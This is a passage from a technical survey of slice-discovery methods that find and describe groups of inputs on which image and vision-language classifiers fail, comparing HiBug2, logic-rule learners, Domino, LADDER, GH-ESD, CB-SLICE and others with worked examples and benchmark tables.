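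It then drafts a list of tags for each attribute before looking at the data and adds to the list after reviewing sample images. This order is meant to stop one image from getting "dog" and another "brown spaniel" for the same attribute, which would split a slice in two.

Adding a tag to a slice never increases the number of images in it, and HiBug2, like SliceLine, uses this to save time. It starts with single tags, discards those with fewer than 10 images, and combines the rest into pairs. It then builds triples only from surviving pairs, and so on. Suppose 80 photographs are rainy and dark, but only eight are dark and show a motorway. HiBug2 discards "dark, motorway" and never counts the photographs that are rainy, dark and show a motorway.

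Chen and colleagues report that this is 510 times faster than checking every combination. Unlike SliceLine, HiBug2 doesn't use the classifier's errors to narrow the search, so it may keep combinations that SliceLine would have ruled out. But a developer comparing ten classifiers on one dataset has to run the search only once.

For each classifier, HiBug2 then removes any slice with higher accuracy than a broader slice that contains it, and ranks the rest from worst to best. This test is much looser than PRIME's, because an extra tag doesn't have to lower accuracy by a minimum amount to be kept. Chen and colleagues found about 500 error slices for CLIP, partly because the test is loose and a slice can have as few as 10 images.

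HiBug2 also suggests slices that are missing from the test images, for example by replacing a tag in a known slice with a similar one. Chen and colleagues report performance declines of up to 64.6% on such slices. PRIME cannot suggest these slices because it needs enough tagged images to measure every rule's accuracy.

### Rules about individual objects

A list of tags doesn't record which object each tag describes. If RAM returns "white", "fox" and "zoo", the image may show a white fox or a red fox beside a white wall. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It gets worse in images with several objects, where "black", "yellow", "car" and "bicycle" could describe a black car and a yellow bicycle or a yellow car and a black bicycle.

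Inductive logic programming can keep the objects distinct. It is a form of machine learning that uses known facts to search for logical rules that explain a set of examples. In a short 2024 proposal, *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera suggested using it to find failure rules. Collevati and colleagues then built and tested such a system, which they described in a longer article with the same title.

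The program starts with a scene description, which lists the objects in each image and their properties. For instance, image 19 contains object 0, a large, yellow, metal utility bike facing south. Images that the classifier got wrong are positive examples, and those it got right are negative examples. The program looks for rules that apply to the positive examples and not to the negative ones. Few real errors follow a perfect rule, so the program allows exceptions but penalizes them. In one version, the penalty is 4 points for missing a positive example and 2 for wrongly including a negative one. Each additional rule also adds a penalty, to keep the list short.

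The images came from a computer program that draws scenes of three to six vehicles. One of the learned rules, in simplified notation, is:

`hard(S) if contains(S, V), utility_bike(V), purple(V), not large(V), not facing_east(V), not facing_southeast(V)`

Here S is an image and V is a vehicle in it. The rule marks an image as hard if it contains a purple utility bike that isn't large and faces neither east nor southeast. Because V refers to the same vehicle throughout the rule, a yellow utility bike beside a purple bus does not satisfy the rule. A list of tags for the whole image would contain "utility bike" and "purple" in both cases.

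Negation also becomes more precise. In a table of tags, "not large" would exclude every image with a large vehicle, including one of a small purple utility bike beside a large bus. The logical rule only requires that the bike itself is not large. Some programs also use negation for exceptions, as in "utility bikes are hard, except those facing east".

A table with one row per vehicle would solve both of these problems, but it would still make it hard to write rules about how objects are related, such as "a bicycle next to a car". The 2024 proposal presented the ability to use such relations as a main advantage of the approach, but Collevati and colleagues have not included them in the working system. Its rules can mention two vehicles in the same image but cannot describe where they are relative to each other.

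### How well the logical rules worked

Collevati and colleagues deliberately created weaknesses so that they could check the failure rules against them. They made five types of vehicle extremely rare in the training images and put each in a different class from a similar-looking type. For example, they labeled the utility bike an "urban bicycle" and the similar mountain bike a "sports bicycle". The object detector YOLOv5 then found only 80% of the urban bicycles, compared with 100% of the sports bicycles. When similar vehicles belonged to the same class, rarity alone caused no problems.

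They repeated the experiment with real photographs of vehicles from ImageNet, and tried three rule-learning programs on both sets:

| Program | Can use negation | Failing classes explained, drawn images | Failing classes explained, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | No | 6 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| FOLD-R++ | Yes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| FastLAS | Yes | 9 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

The table counts a class as explained if the program found a suitable rule in at least one of its settings. This favors FastLAS, which often found nothing when the penalty for adding a rule was high. FastLAS also exceeded its one-hour limit on three of the nine classes when it had to use all the drawn images.

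The programs returned many different rules, which the researchers simplified by hand. They pooled the rules from all programs and settings and kept the properties that appeared in at least a third of them. For urban bicycles, 98.7% of the rules included the utility bike, 35.5% included facing north and 34.2% included facing south. The vehicle type was the planted weakness, but the directions were a new finding. The detector may have confused the two kinds of bicycle more often when they were shown from the front or back. The programs all worked from the same errors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

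To repair the detector, Collevati and colleagues added 500 drawn images of each slice they had found and trained it further. It then detected 94% of the urban bicycles, and 98% after a second round. This supports the finding about utility bikes but is only weak evidence about direction, because extra images of utility bikes facing other ways might have helped just as much.

The results on photographs give weaker support for logical rules. Each of the four final rules was a single concept ("tandem bicycle", "moped", "jeep" or "station wagon"), which PRIME could also have expressed. The case for logical rules therefore depends on the drawn scenes, where each image contains several vehicles with known properties. Photographs of busy streets would be a better test than ImageNet, whose images usually have one main object.

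### Explaining a drop in accuracy after deployment

Rules over concepts can also describe data drift, in which the inputs to a classifier change after training. In *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules* (2025), Basci, Greco and colleagues tested this on a classifier that predicts gender from CelebA portraits. They removed all men with earrings from the training data, then gave the classifier about 1,400 portraits of such men. Its accuracy fell from 98% on ordinary portraits to 89% on these.

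Basci and colleagues fitted a decision tree to distinguish the new portraits from ordinary ones. One of its rules, "earrings, no lipstick, beard", marked a portrait as new with a confidence of 1.00. The tree had no column for gender, so the beard and lack of lipstick served as a proxy for "man", and the tree recovered almost exactly what the researchers had removed.

This rule is useful to someone who sees accuracy fall and doesn't know what has changed. But it identifies new portraits, not mistakes, and the classifier was right about 89% of the new portraits. To turn it into a failure rule, a developer would still have to count the errors on portraits of men with beards and earrings.

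The researchers also fitted a tree to the classifier's predictions to explain why accuracy fell. Every rule in the tree that included earrings predicted "not male". The new portraits all showed men with earrings, so the classifier would have been wrong about all of them if it had followed those rules. It was wrong about only 11%. The tree matched the classifier about 90% of the time on ordinary portraits, but it was fitted without any examples of men with earrings. Earrings may well push the classifier towards "not male", but much less strongly than the tree suggests.

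### When the tagger is wrong

All these methods rely on a tagger, which also makes mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues checked RAM on 100 butterfly images and 55 tags. On average, 86.85% of the tags it assigned were correct, and it found 81.85% of those it should have assigned. These errors add up as rules include more tags. If the errors were independent, only about two thirds of the images in a three-tag slice would show all three concepts, and the slice would contain just over half of the images that do.

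Random mistakes like these usually weaken a rule without creating a false one. In the invented traffic-light example, the detector misses 40% of the signals in rainy, dark photographs and about 7% in the others. With RAM's error rates, about a quarter of the photographs tagged "rainy" and "dark" would not be both, and the measured error rate for the tagged group would fall to about 32%, still more than three times the base error rate of 10%.

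Mistakes that follow a pattern are more serious. The tagger may do worse on images that are also hard for the classifier, and these images matter most. The butterfly check provides little evidence about such mistakes, because the classifier recognised almost every butterfly.

Basci and colleagues learned their rules from human labels, but they also trained two automatic concept detectors. The better one was right about earrings 83% of the time on ordinary portraits, but both missed the earrings on every man in the new portraits. Basci and colleagues attribute this to the small size of men's earrings. A more likely reason for such a complete failure is that the detectors were trained on the same portraits as the classifier, none of which showed a man with earrings. With these detectors' tags, the drift tree would have classed every new portrait as ordinary. A tagger trained on other data would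 be less likely to have the same gap.

Wrong labels can also produce misleading rules. One of PRIME's rules for cats is "tiger" and "walk", with an accuracy of 28.57%. The rules for cats also include the tags "zoo", "enclosure" and "habitat", which suggests that some of the images show real tigers labeled "cat", although RAM may have mistaken striped cats for tigers. If the labels are wrong, the classifier may have been right, and the developer should correct the labels instead of collecting more photographs of cats.

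Testing the rules on new images would not reveal either problem, because the tags and labels would come from the same sources. A developer has to look at a sample of images from the slice, which is easier with tags than with clusters because each image either shows a tiger or doesn't. Collevati and colleagues avoided description errors in their experiments by using exact descriptions of the drawn scenes and correcting GPT-4.1's descriptions of the photographs by hand. Their results therefore don't show how well logical rules would work with uncorrected descriptions.

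Methods based on embeddings, like those based on tags, depend on a second network, usually CLIP. Taggers are improving, but this will help less when the vocabulary lacks the right word. RAM was built for everyday scenes, and Rezaei and colleagues expect it to be less useful for specialised images, such as medical ones. Even with ordinary photographs, if low winter sun causes the missed stop signs and no tag records it, the search may find nothing, or it may return "snow" because snow and low sun often occur together.

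## Grouping the errors first and describing the groups afterwards

A search over tags can miss errors that no tag describes, such as stop signs a model fails to detect in low winter sun. Slice discovery methods based on embeddings may still find these errors, because they first look for groups of similar inputs with many errors and name the groups afterwards.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, found several errors that few people would have put on a list. They examined a program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative. The first group that their method returned contained Amazon reviews in Spanish, which the program consistently labelled negative because it had learned only from English. They also trained a network to classify gender on FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 face photographs with labels for age, race and gender. The method returned groups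 of faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. A search over FairFace's labels could have found the groups defined by age or race, but it has no label for profile views or shadows.

The Spotlight method works on the network's last-layer embedding. It places a sphere in this space, then moves and resizes it to make the average loss inside as high as possible, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Inputs near the centre count more than those near the edge. The sphere must cover a minimum share of the data (2% for images), because otherwise it would shrink to the single worst mistake. To find another group, Spotlight reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

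*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect errors to form groups in this space. A network's answer for an image depends only on the image's last-layer embedding. If rainy and dry photographs of traffic lights had the same distribution of embeddings, the network would miss the same share of both. So if it misses more traffic lights in the rain, the embedding must at least partly separate the two kinds of photograph.

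The argument is sound, but it guarantees little. If the network misses 40% of the signals in one slice and 7% in another, at least 33% of each slice must not overlap with the other. The remaining 67% could be completely mixed, and a clustering algorithm might not find the difference.

Sohoni and colleagues' method, GEORGE, clusters the examples in each class separately in a compressed version of the last layer, then uses the clusters to retrain the network. They found that standard clustering often missed small groups, which frequently had the most errors, so GEORGE makes extra clusters and filters out those that look spurious. d'Eon and colleagues ran GEORGE on FairFace and found that the faces in each cluster had the same label but little else in common. Unlike GEORGE, Spotlight can return a group that spans several classes, such as ImageNet photographs of green plants, often with an animal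 hidden among them.

Neither method names its groups. D'Eon and colleagues named the image groups by looking at the images, but they couldn't see a pattern by reading the reviews, so they compared word frequencies instead. They report that their results on chest X-rays and question answering were more ambiguous.

### How Domino forms and names its groups

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automated the naming of the groups. It first embeds every image with CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so a photograph of a wet street lies near the phrase "wet street". For chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, it uses similar models trained on medical data paired with written reports.

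Domino then divides the images into groups with a mixture model, which assumes that each image comes from one of a fixed number of groups. For every group, the model estimates its share of the data, the centre and spread of its embeddings, and how often each true label and each prediction occurs in it. It chooses these estimates to make the following total, taken over all images, as large as possible:

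log of the sum over groups of [P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ]

Here P(embedding | group) is the probability of the image's embedding if the image belongs to that group, and the label and prediction terms are defined the same way. The user sets γ. At γ = 0, labels and predictions have no effect, so Domino groups images that look alike. A higher γ makes the groups more uniform in the kind of error they contain.

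Suppose two equally large groups contain only real traffic lights, and the detector misses 10% of them in group A and 80% in group B. One photograph's embedding fits A better than B, by 0.6 to 0.4. With γ = 0, the photograph has a 60% probability of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the probability also depends on whether the detector missed the light. If it did, the probability of B is 0.4 × 0.8 ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 84%. If it found the light, the same calculation gives 87% for A. Two photographs that look the same can therefore end up in different groups if the detector missed the light in only one of them.

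Domino names a group by averaging the embeddings of the group's images and subtracting the average embedding for the group's most common class. It then searches a list of several thousand phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed traffic lights would probably be "traffic light".

Domino still needs a list of phrases, so it only partly avoids the vocabulary problem. But a missing phrase does less harm in Domino than a missing tag does in PRIME, because Domino forms the group without it and a person can still look at the images.

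### Testing Domino on known slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases with weaknesses they knew. Each consists of a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model does badly. They produced the slices in three ways:

- **Rare slices.** One kind of input made up only 1% to 10% of its class.
- **Correlation slices.** The class was correlated with something else, such as a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the model could learn to rely on the tube.
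- **Noisy label slices.** Up to 30% of the labels for one kind of input were wrong.

Some of the models were real networks, kept only if their accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice. The others were simulated predictions, with errors outside the slice scattered at random. A method that misses the known slice in a real network may have found another genuine weakness, which the simulations rule out.

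The main measure is Precision@10. For each known slice, the researchers take the ten top-ranked members of every group that the method returned and count how many belong to the slice. They keep the count for the best-matching group, divide it by ten, and average the results over the known slices. For example, suppose that a detector has two known slices, "rainy and dark" and "glare on the lens", and a method returns three groups:

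| Known slice | Members in top ten of group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy and dark | 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Glare on the lens | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |

Precision@10 is 0.5. This measure doesn't reflect how much of a slice the method found, since a group with only ten of the 80 rainy, dark photographs could still score 1. It also doesn't penalize useless groups, and a developer who doesn't know the true slices can't tell which group is the best match.

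Domino found the known slice in 36% of the test cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues then changed one part of Domino at a time. With simulated predictions on natural images, CLIP's embedding gave a Precision@10 of 0.57, 9 points higher than that of BiT, a network trained only on images. With predictions from real networks, CLIP and BiT did equally well. Both beat the classifier's own last layer by nearly 15 points, although the gap was much smaller for correlation slices. A classifier that relies on chest tubes has to represent them, so its own embedding is more useful in such cases.

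The mixture model also helped with rare slices and noisy-label slices in natural images, where it scored 0.64, about twice as high as GEORGE with the same embeddings. But on correlation slices it scored lower than a very simple baseline that groups images by true label and prediction, which would put all the missed traffic lights in one group. If the detector has learned to rely on one misleading correlation, most of those misses will have the same cause, and further clustering only separates them.

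Domino's descriptions were less reliable than its groups. The top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 34.7% of the test cases with rare slices, 41.0% of those with a misleading correlation and 39.0% of those with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases in about half of the cases. When the top phrase isn't the slice's name, it could still be informative if it is related.

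### Grouping by appearance or by cause

Later methods differ mainly in what they treat as similar. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that clusters are easier to find in fewer dimensions. Their method, PlaneSpot, compresses the classifier's last layer to two numbers per image and adds the classifier's confidence in the true class as a third. It clusters the images by these three numbers and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors. Within one class, this gives the same order as ranking by error rate times error coverage, as Singla and colleagues do.

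*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) looks for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, it fits a linear classifier in CLIP's space to separate the images that the network got right from those it got wrong. Captions that lie far on the "wrong" side then describe the failure. Because each class gets only one direction, the method would blend two unrelated problems with the same class.

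Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) object in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* that a classifier can get similar-looking images wrong for different reasons, so they group errors by the training examples that caused them. They estimate how much the loss on each test image would change if the developer removed a given training image and retrained the network. They treat two errors as similar if the same training images raised or lowered the loss on both. With thousands of training images, each error's list of estimates is too long to cluster, so they compress it to an influence embedding of 100 numbers, which approximately preserves the estimates.

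Wang and colleagues found an ImageNet group that contained both vine snakes and analogue clocks, a combination people would be unlikely to think of. The training images that most harmed the group's predictions came from several classes, but all showed a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. Errors like this are the ones a list of tags is least likely to reveal, though a person still had to notice the clock hands. The method also requires the training data and full access to the network, while Domino needs only the classifier's predictions.

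Influence embeddings beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons on Eyuboglu and colleagues' test cases with real networks. The largest difference was on rare slices in natural images, where influence embeddings had a Precision@10 of 0.65 and Domino had 0.40.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version of SpotCheck, a test that Plumb and colleagues designed to measure false alarms as well. The classifier has to decide whether a drawing of coloured shapes contains a square. The researchers deliberately mislabel certain combinations in the training data, such as squares with circles, so they know every weakness the classifier has. The discovery rate is the share of these weaknesses that a method finds, and the false discovery rate is the share of the method's groups that match none of the weaknesses.

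| Method | What it clusters or splits | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Features of an adversarially trained network | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Domino | CLIP embedding | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Spotlight | Classifier's last layer | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| PlaneSpot | Last layer in two dimensions, with confidence | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Influence embeddings | Effects of training examples | 0.91 | 0.15 |

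Wang and colleagues' method leads PlaneSpot by less than the 0.09 uncertainty they report for their own discovery rate, and it returned about twice the share of false groups. Domino does worse on these drawings of shapes than the methods that use the classifier's own last layer, but better on natural images. This is probably because Domino uses CLIP, which learned from captioned photographs, while the classifier had to represent the mislabelled combinations to learn the wrong answers. CLIP is therefore a good first choice for ordinary photographs, and the classifier's own embedding is worth trying for unusual images.

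### When a description does not fit its group

Every method in the table except Barlow forms a group before anyone describes it, so the description may be wrong. Sometimes the group has no short description, as Rezaei and colleagues' findings about CLIP's distances suggest. In other cases the description is accurate, but the group is unrepresentative of the images that fit it. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% could lead a developer to think that the classifier always fails on these photographs. Domino is prone to this because γ separates misclassified images from correctly classified ones that look the same.

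The methods deal with poor descriptions in different ways:

- **Domino** ranks the whole list of phrases, so a developer can read past the first and compare several with the images.
- **Spotlight and PlaneSpot** leave the description to people. Johnson and colleagues have tested whether people can do this with PlaneSpot and Domino.
- **Failure directions** can be turned into pictures. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues feed the direction to an image generator, which provides a check on the caption.
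- **Influence embeddings** come with the harmful training images, which may reveal a common cause when the group itself looks incoherent.

None of these corrects the misleading error rate in the zebra example. To correct it, the developer has to find all the images that match the description, including those the classifier got right, and count the errors among them. More recent methods do this by treating the description as a hypothesis to test.

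### LADDER and hypotheses from a language model

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, argue that clusters are often incoherent and that fixed lists of tags lack specialist knowledge. They use a language model to propose what is wrong. LADDER analyses one class at a time:

1. It maps the classifier's embedding into a space shared with text, such as CLIP's.
2. It subtracts the average position of the misclassified images from the average position of the correct ones, and retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences that best match the difference. The sentences come from image captions or radiology reports.
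3. GPT-4o reads the sentences, without seeing any images, and proposes properties that the classifier may depend on.
4. LADDER scores every image of the class for each property. If the error rate among the low-scoring images is at least 10 percentage points above that of the whole class, they form an error slice.

In all the resulting failure rules, the classifier fails more often when something is absent. For chest X-rays, the retrieved sentences often mentioned chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs with a tube and 31% without one. This is a serious weakness because patients without a tube are usually the ones who still need a diagnosis. In bird photographs, the classifier correctly classified 97.3% of flying waterbirds and 68.6% of the others.

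Sentences can also express relations that a list of tags cannot. Ghosh and colleagues made a set of drawings in which every example of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, and LADDER identified the position of the boxes as the problem. LADDER can use records as well as captions. For a mammogram classifier, it found that accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding the brightness of the image.

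Testing each hypothesis on all images of the class answers the zebra objection, but LADDER's test is not fully independent of the classifier's errors. It scores the images using the classifier's own embedding, and it chose the sentences because they pointed from wrong answers towards correct ones in that embedding. Low-scoring images will therefore tend to be errors even if the language model has named the wrong property. Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere report a performance of 60.3% for a conventionally trained classifier on patients without chest tubes, far above 31%. The gap may come from a difference in how they measured the two figures, but scores that partly track the errors would also produce it. The test based on patients' ages doesn't have this problem, because the ages come from the records.

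### GH-ESD and errors on individual objects

A detector may find nine of the ten bicycles in an image and miss one. Most slice discovery methods assign a single result to the whole image, so the nine correct detections obscure the error. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Apple, December 2025) tests hypotheses on individual objects instead.

GH-ESD gets its hypotheses from a short description of the task and from sample images. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first uses the description to list likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then describes regions of the sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. To match a hypothesis to an object, GH-ESD gives a vision-language model the hypothesis, the image and a box around the object, and compares the probabilities of answering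 "yes" and "no" to get a score between 0 and 1.

A score can be wrong because the vision-language model may report things that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues therefore check whether the error rate rises with the score, rather than just counting the errors among the matches. They argue that it should rise if "partly hidden by a person" really describes a weakness. GH-ESD sorts the objects that score above 0.5 and measures how steeply the error rate rises with the score within a sliding window. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2, or 2 percentage points for every 0.1 increase in the score.

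This test is more lenient than its reasoning justifies. Zhang and colleagues allow windows with as few as five objects. If five objects score 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 10. The test could also reject a real weakness if the detector fails equally often on every object that scores above 0.5. They also tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between score and error and a p-value below 0.05. It did just as well overall, so there is little reason to prefer the steepest slope.

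They tested GH-ESD on a new benchmark, GESD, made from about 12,000 public images. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, and collected the mistakes. Three researchers then defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to them. The results for detection were:

| Method | Precision@5 | Precision@10 | Precision@20 |
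|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS, adapted to this task | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| HiBug, adapted to this task | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| HiBug2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| GH-ESD | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

FACTS is a clustering method that first retrains the classifier to rely more heavily on misleading correlations. GH-ESD is barely ahead of HiBug2 for the first five objects, but its lead grows further down the list. GH-ESD also returned only 102 hypotheses, which are easier to read than HiBug2's 3,666 combinations of tags. Of the hypotheses, 74% were relevant to a known slice, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the relevance and had also helped to write GH-ESD's hypotheses.

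Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the known slices with the correct answer. This makes the benchmark easier than real use in one respect, because there are no scattered mistakes to distort a method's results.

Used alone, the language model's list of likely difficulties reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for hypotheses drawn from the images. The two together reached 0.73. So most of GH-ESD's success comes from difficulties that a well-informed person could have listed in advance. This is partly because the benchmark consists of slices that three experts recognised and could put into words. An oddity like the clock hands and snakes would be less likely to appear in it.

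Clustering remains competitive when each image has one main subject. Zhang and colleagues compared Precision@10 on three older benchmarks. Waterbirds has birds on misleading backgrounds, CelebA has a misleading link between gender and blond hair, and NICO++ links objects to settings at three levels of strength.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure directions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
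| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24–0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32–0.54 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56–0.62 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.69 |

Domino beats LADDER on the first two datasets, although Ghosh and colleagues reported that LADDER outperformed Domino in all their experiments. Waterbirds is too easy to show which of the best methods is better. On the harder NICO++, FACTS comes close to GH-ESD without using a language model, but it retrains the classifier, so the version it examines differs somewhat from the one the developer plans to use.

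### Training a model to ask difficult questions

All these methods depend on the errors in an existing test set. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead create new errors in a vision-language model that answers questions about photographs. They train a second model to generate questions that the first gets wrong.

The system has three parts. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions, the target model answers them, and a larger model checks whether each question is valid and each answer correct. A valid question must be grammatical, stand alone, require the photograph and have one clear answer. Only the questioner learns. It receives

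reward = a × (difference from earlier questions + rarity of opening words) × valid × wrong − b × invalid

where "valid", "wrong" and "invalid" are each 1 or 0, and a and b are fixed weights. The questioner is therefore rewarded only for a valid question that the target answers incorrectly, and more so if the question is unlike those that have already worked. The first term in brackets compares it with earlier successful questions about the same photograph. The second falls as more questions begin with the same two words, such as "How many".

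Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs and a small target model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with a copy of the same model as the questioner. A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the results:

| Questioner | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2% | 109 |
| ConMe, an earlier method based on prompts | 39.9% | 107 |
| Trained, full reward | 47.6% | 126 |
| Trained, no reward for variety | 66.7% | 108 |

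The last row shows why the reward has to include variety. Without a reward for variety, the questioner found more failures but kept reusing a few question templates that had already worked.

Some of the failures may come from poor questions. One asked which traffic light was immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which many people would find hard to follow. Human judges agreed with 80% of Gemini's decisions about whether a question was valid and 75% of its decisions about whether the target had failed. Jain and colleagues report that their human study still confirmed the advantage over the other methods.

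To describe the failures, they prompt a model to list the skills each question requires, cluster these skills and use a language model to name the clusters. The names are broad, such as "sign recognition", and the objection about descriptions applies to them too. Target models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters failed on 57.5%, 49.2% and 49.9% of the questions in that cluster. The questions came from a model trained to find difficult ones, so these rates don't measure how often the target would misread signs in ordinary use. Measuring that would require a separate set of questions about signs, not selected for difficulty.

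## Reading failures from the concepts and rules the classifier itself uses

Most of the methods described so far, including PRIME, Domino and LADDER, use one model to describe another model's errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that these descriptions are not connected to how the classifier reached its answers. A description may fit the failed images well and still be wrong about why the classifier failed on them. It may also reflect the biases of the model that supplied it.

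An alternative is to examine a concept bottleneck model, whose reasoning is partly visible. The model predicts the class only from its predicted concepts, so a developer can change one concept by hand, such as switching "lit lamp" from absent to present, and see how the predicted class changes. Researchers call this an intervention.

### How CB-SLICE traces errors to concepts

CB-SLICE takes the validation images that a concept bottleneck model misclassified and first looks for the concepts that matter most to those answers. For one image and one concept, the score is

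effect on prediction = (1 − p) × D(answer with the concept absent, original answer) + p × D(answer with the concept present, original answer)

p is the probability the model assigns to the concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

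It then converts the probability p of each of these concepts to its logit, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and clusters the errors by these logits. Like Domino, it uses a mixture model, but it favours clusters whose errors share the same true and predicted concepts instead of the same label and prediction.

CB-SLICE names a cluster by repeating the first calculation with cluster membership in place of the answer. The cluster's keywords are the concepts whose change would do most to move images out of it.

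Suppose that the invented traffic-light detector is a concept bottleneck model. It gives a photograph of a real traffic light only a 20% probability of showing one, and the photograph belongs to cluster A with a probability of 90% and to cluster B with 10%:

| Concept | Probability (p) | Traffic light, if concept absent / present | Effect on prediction | Cluster A, if concept absent / present | Effect on cluster |
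|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit lamp | 0.3 | 20% / 90% | 0.344 | 95% / 20% | 0.421 |
| Rain | 0.9 | 30% / 20% | 0.003 | 85% / 91% | 0.002 |

For the lit lamp, the effect on the prediction is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × [0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.8)] = 0.344. The first term is zero because Konforti and colleagues pass each concept to the final step as either present or absent, and a lamp with a probability of 0.3 already counts as absent. "Lit lamp" would become cluster A's keyword, marked as wrongly predicted absent.

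The formula can give a more serious mistake a lower score. If the model had given the lit lamp a probability of 0.02, the mistake would be more serious, but the score would fall to 0.02 × 1.146 = 0.023. CB-SLICE keeps only ten concepts, so it may leave out one that the model gets wrong with great confidence.

Finally, CB-SLICE ranks the clusters so that a developer can start with the most informative. It ranks a cluster higher if the model gave its images the same wrong answer and similar logits, and it penalizes very small clusters.

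### Results on four datasets

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weaknesses. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are both rare in training. In CelebA, the model predicts a person's sex from 39 other attributes, and one of the known slices is blond men. In MetaShift, cats are mostly indoors and dogs are mostly outdoors. In MNIST-Sum, the model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. The researchers coloured 90% of the (1,1) pairs red and removed 90% of the (2,2) pairs.

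The table shows results for models trained first to predict the concepts and then to predict the class. The first number is Precision@10. The second is the share of the best-matching cluster that belongs to the known slice, averaged over the slices.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
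| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

CB-SLICE leads on three datasets, while GEORGE matches it on MetaShift. GEORGE clusters each class separately, which suits MetaShift because each known slice is one class in its less common setting. When the researchers trained the concepts and the class together, CB-SLICE scored 0.91 on MetaShift, Domino 0.86 and GEORGE 0.84.

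The comparison favours CB-SLICE in several ways. It clusters only the errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is the likely reason for its lead. On Waterbirds, the two known slices make up about 5% of the validation images, but the published accuracies imply they contain about 44% of the errors. A random group of errors would therefore contain far more of a known slice than a random group of images. CB-SLICE also used ten clusters on Waterbirds, compared with four for Domino, and Precision@10 counts only the best match. HiBug2 had to search all the classes together, although the known slices in Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift depend on the class. Comparing CB-SLICE with a version of Domino or GEORGE that was given only the errors would be a better test.

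The paper is also inconsistent about the second known slice in CelebA. It describes the slice as women with heavy makeup, but its accuracy figures show the weakness in women without lipstick. The model was right about 68.4% of them and 98.3% of women wearing lipstick. The description is probably a mistake, but it leaves some doubt about which slice CB-SLICE recovered.

Concept bottleneck models were also much less accurate than ordinary networks on some of these slices. An ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land. The concept model correctly classified 47.7% when trained sequentially and 63.6% when trained jointly. For women without lipstick, the ordinary network's accuracy was 95.1%.

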